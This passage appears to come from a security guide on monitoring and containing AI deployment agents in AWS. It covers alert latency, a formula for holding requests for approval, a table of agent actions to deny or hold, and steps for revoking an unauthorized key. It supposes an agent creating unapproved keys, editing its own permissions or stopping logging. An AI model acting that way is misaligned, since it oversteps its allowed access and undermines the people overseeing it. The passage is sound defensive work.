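For identity events, such a policy could send a person every alert about a new administrator key or a change to an agent's own permissions. The model could still find the key's owner, list what the key can do and look for a matching ticket. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a long-term study of a working centre where analysts used language models in a similar way, to gather context, and didn't rely on them for final decisions.

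### From log entry to containment

Even a correct alert takes time to produce a response. With invented but plausible times for the human steps, the response to deploy-agent's new key might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:17 | The agent creates the key |
| 09:23 | CloudTrail delivers the record |
| 09:28 | A scheduled search raises an alert |
| 09:43 | An analyst opens the alert |
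| 10:03 | The analyst establishes that nobody approved the key |
| 10:05 | The analyst deactivates the key |

The key works for 48 minutes. An intrusion that takes under ten minutes, like the one Sysdig described, would be over before the 09:28 alert. An instant alert would save 11 minutes, but the human steps would still take 37.

The same response would be fast enough to interrupt a 72-hour intrusion like the one Sygnia investigated, if somebody was on duty. It would also limit the damage if an agent stored a key for next week's release and nobody else had a copy.

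Only an automatic response can stop an intrusion that takes minutes. A program can deactivate a key as soon as the event arrives, but if an alert with a precision of 0.9% triggers it, more than 99% of its interventions will be mistakes. The trigger has to be much narrower, such as a new administrator key created by a role that isn't on the approved list. It also helps to choose an action that is easy to undo. An engineer can quickly reactivate a deactivated key but can't recover a deleted one.

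### What to deny, hold or only report

If the harm comes faster than the response, the company has to stop the request before it takes effect. It can deny the request outright or hold it until a person approves it. Holding makes sense when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the cost of waiting:

```
hold if p × H > W

p = chance that a request of this kind is unauthorized
H = harm it would do before containment
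W = cost of making one request wait for approval
```

Suppose holding a request for review costs the shop $200. If 2 in 20,000 requests are unauthorized, holding them all is worthwhile only if each unauthorized request would cause more than $2 million of damage on average. Changes to an administrator role's trust policy are rarer and more suspicious. If 1% of them are unauthorized, holding them is worthwhile once the average damage exceeds $20,000. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every unauthorized request, but it shows why a company should hold a few specific kinds of change rather than all identity changes.

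If an agent has no legitimate need for an act, denying it costs almost nothing. For a deployment agent, the choices might be:

| Act by the agent | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit its own policies, remove its permission boundary or stop a trail | Deny | No release requires it, and it weakens other controls |
| Create a user or a long-lived key | Deny if programs use roles; otherwise hold | The access can outlast the task, and a copied key works immediately |
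| Change who can assume a stronger role, or register an identity provider | Hold | Sometimes necessary, but rare and potentially lasting |
| Create a role with the required boundary | Alert if no ticket matches | Common, and the boundary limits the harm |
| Replace the code of a function under an approved role | Log only | Part of every release |

IAM either allows a request or refuses it, and has no "pending" state. To hold a request for approval, the company therefore has to deny the agent permission to make the change and give that permission to a separate program, which makes the change after a person approves it. The agent must not be able to control that program or approve its own requests.

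Approval requests can cause the same fatigue as alerts. A reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless requests for every bad one will start approving them without reading them. If approvals for an action become routine, the company should find a safer way for agents to do it, such as a role that already has the narrow permission they keep requesting.

### Containing an unauthorized credential

Once an analyst has confirmed that nobody approved build-user's new key, the order of the next steps matters.

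1. **Preserve evidence.** The analyst saves the key's identifier, its last use and the CloudTrail records, along with the agent's transcript, which may disappear if somebody shuts the agent down. This should take a minute or two. If the key is in active use, the analyst should deactivate it first, because deactivation doesn't erase its history.

2. **Disable the credential.** Deactivating an access key makes AWS reject later requests signed with it. AWS adds that if the user also has a console password, the team has to block that separately. The team should also stop deploy-agent from creating a replacement, by denying it that permission or pausing the agent.

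3. **End active sessions.** Anyone who used the key to assume a role still has temporary credentials that work without it. AWS's instructions for unauthorized keys don't cover this step. The team has to block new sign-ins to each affected role and then revoke its existing sessions.

4. **Remove what the new identity created.** The key may have made other users, roles, keys or policy changes, each of which could restore access.

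If the team removed these before ending the sessions, an active session could simply create them again.

The fourth step can uncover more credentials, and the team has to repeat the process for each of them. It should start from the agent's session, because that session created the first key:

```
to_check = [ ASIAEXAMPLE1 ]      # deploy-agent's session

while to_check is not empty:
    take the next credential C from to_check
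    save the records of all requests made with C
    disable C, or deny its session

    for each change made with C:
        if it created or obtained a credential:
            add that credential to to_check
        if it created an identity or changed a policy:
            add the change to the removal list

review the removal list and undo the unauthorized changes
```

In the example, the first pass finds the policy edit and `AKIAEXAMPLE2`, and the second finds whatever anyone did with that key. Both passes miss anything the log didn't record, so the team should also compare the current inventory with one from before the incident.

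Disabling credentials one at a time is too slow when an intruder may hold some that the team hasn't found. Sygnia recommends restricting cloud management to trusted network addresses, which blocks stolen keys used from anywhere else, including keys nobody has identified. This restriction wouldn't stop deploy-agent if the agent's host is on the trusted list, so the team would still have to pause the agent or deny its role.
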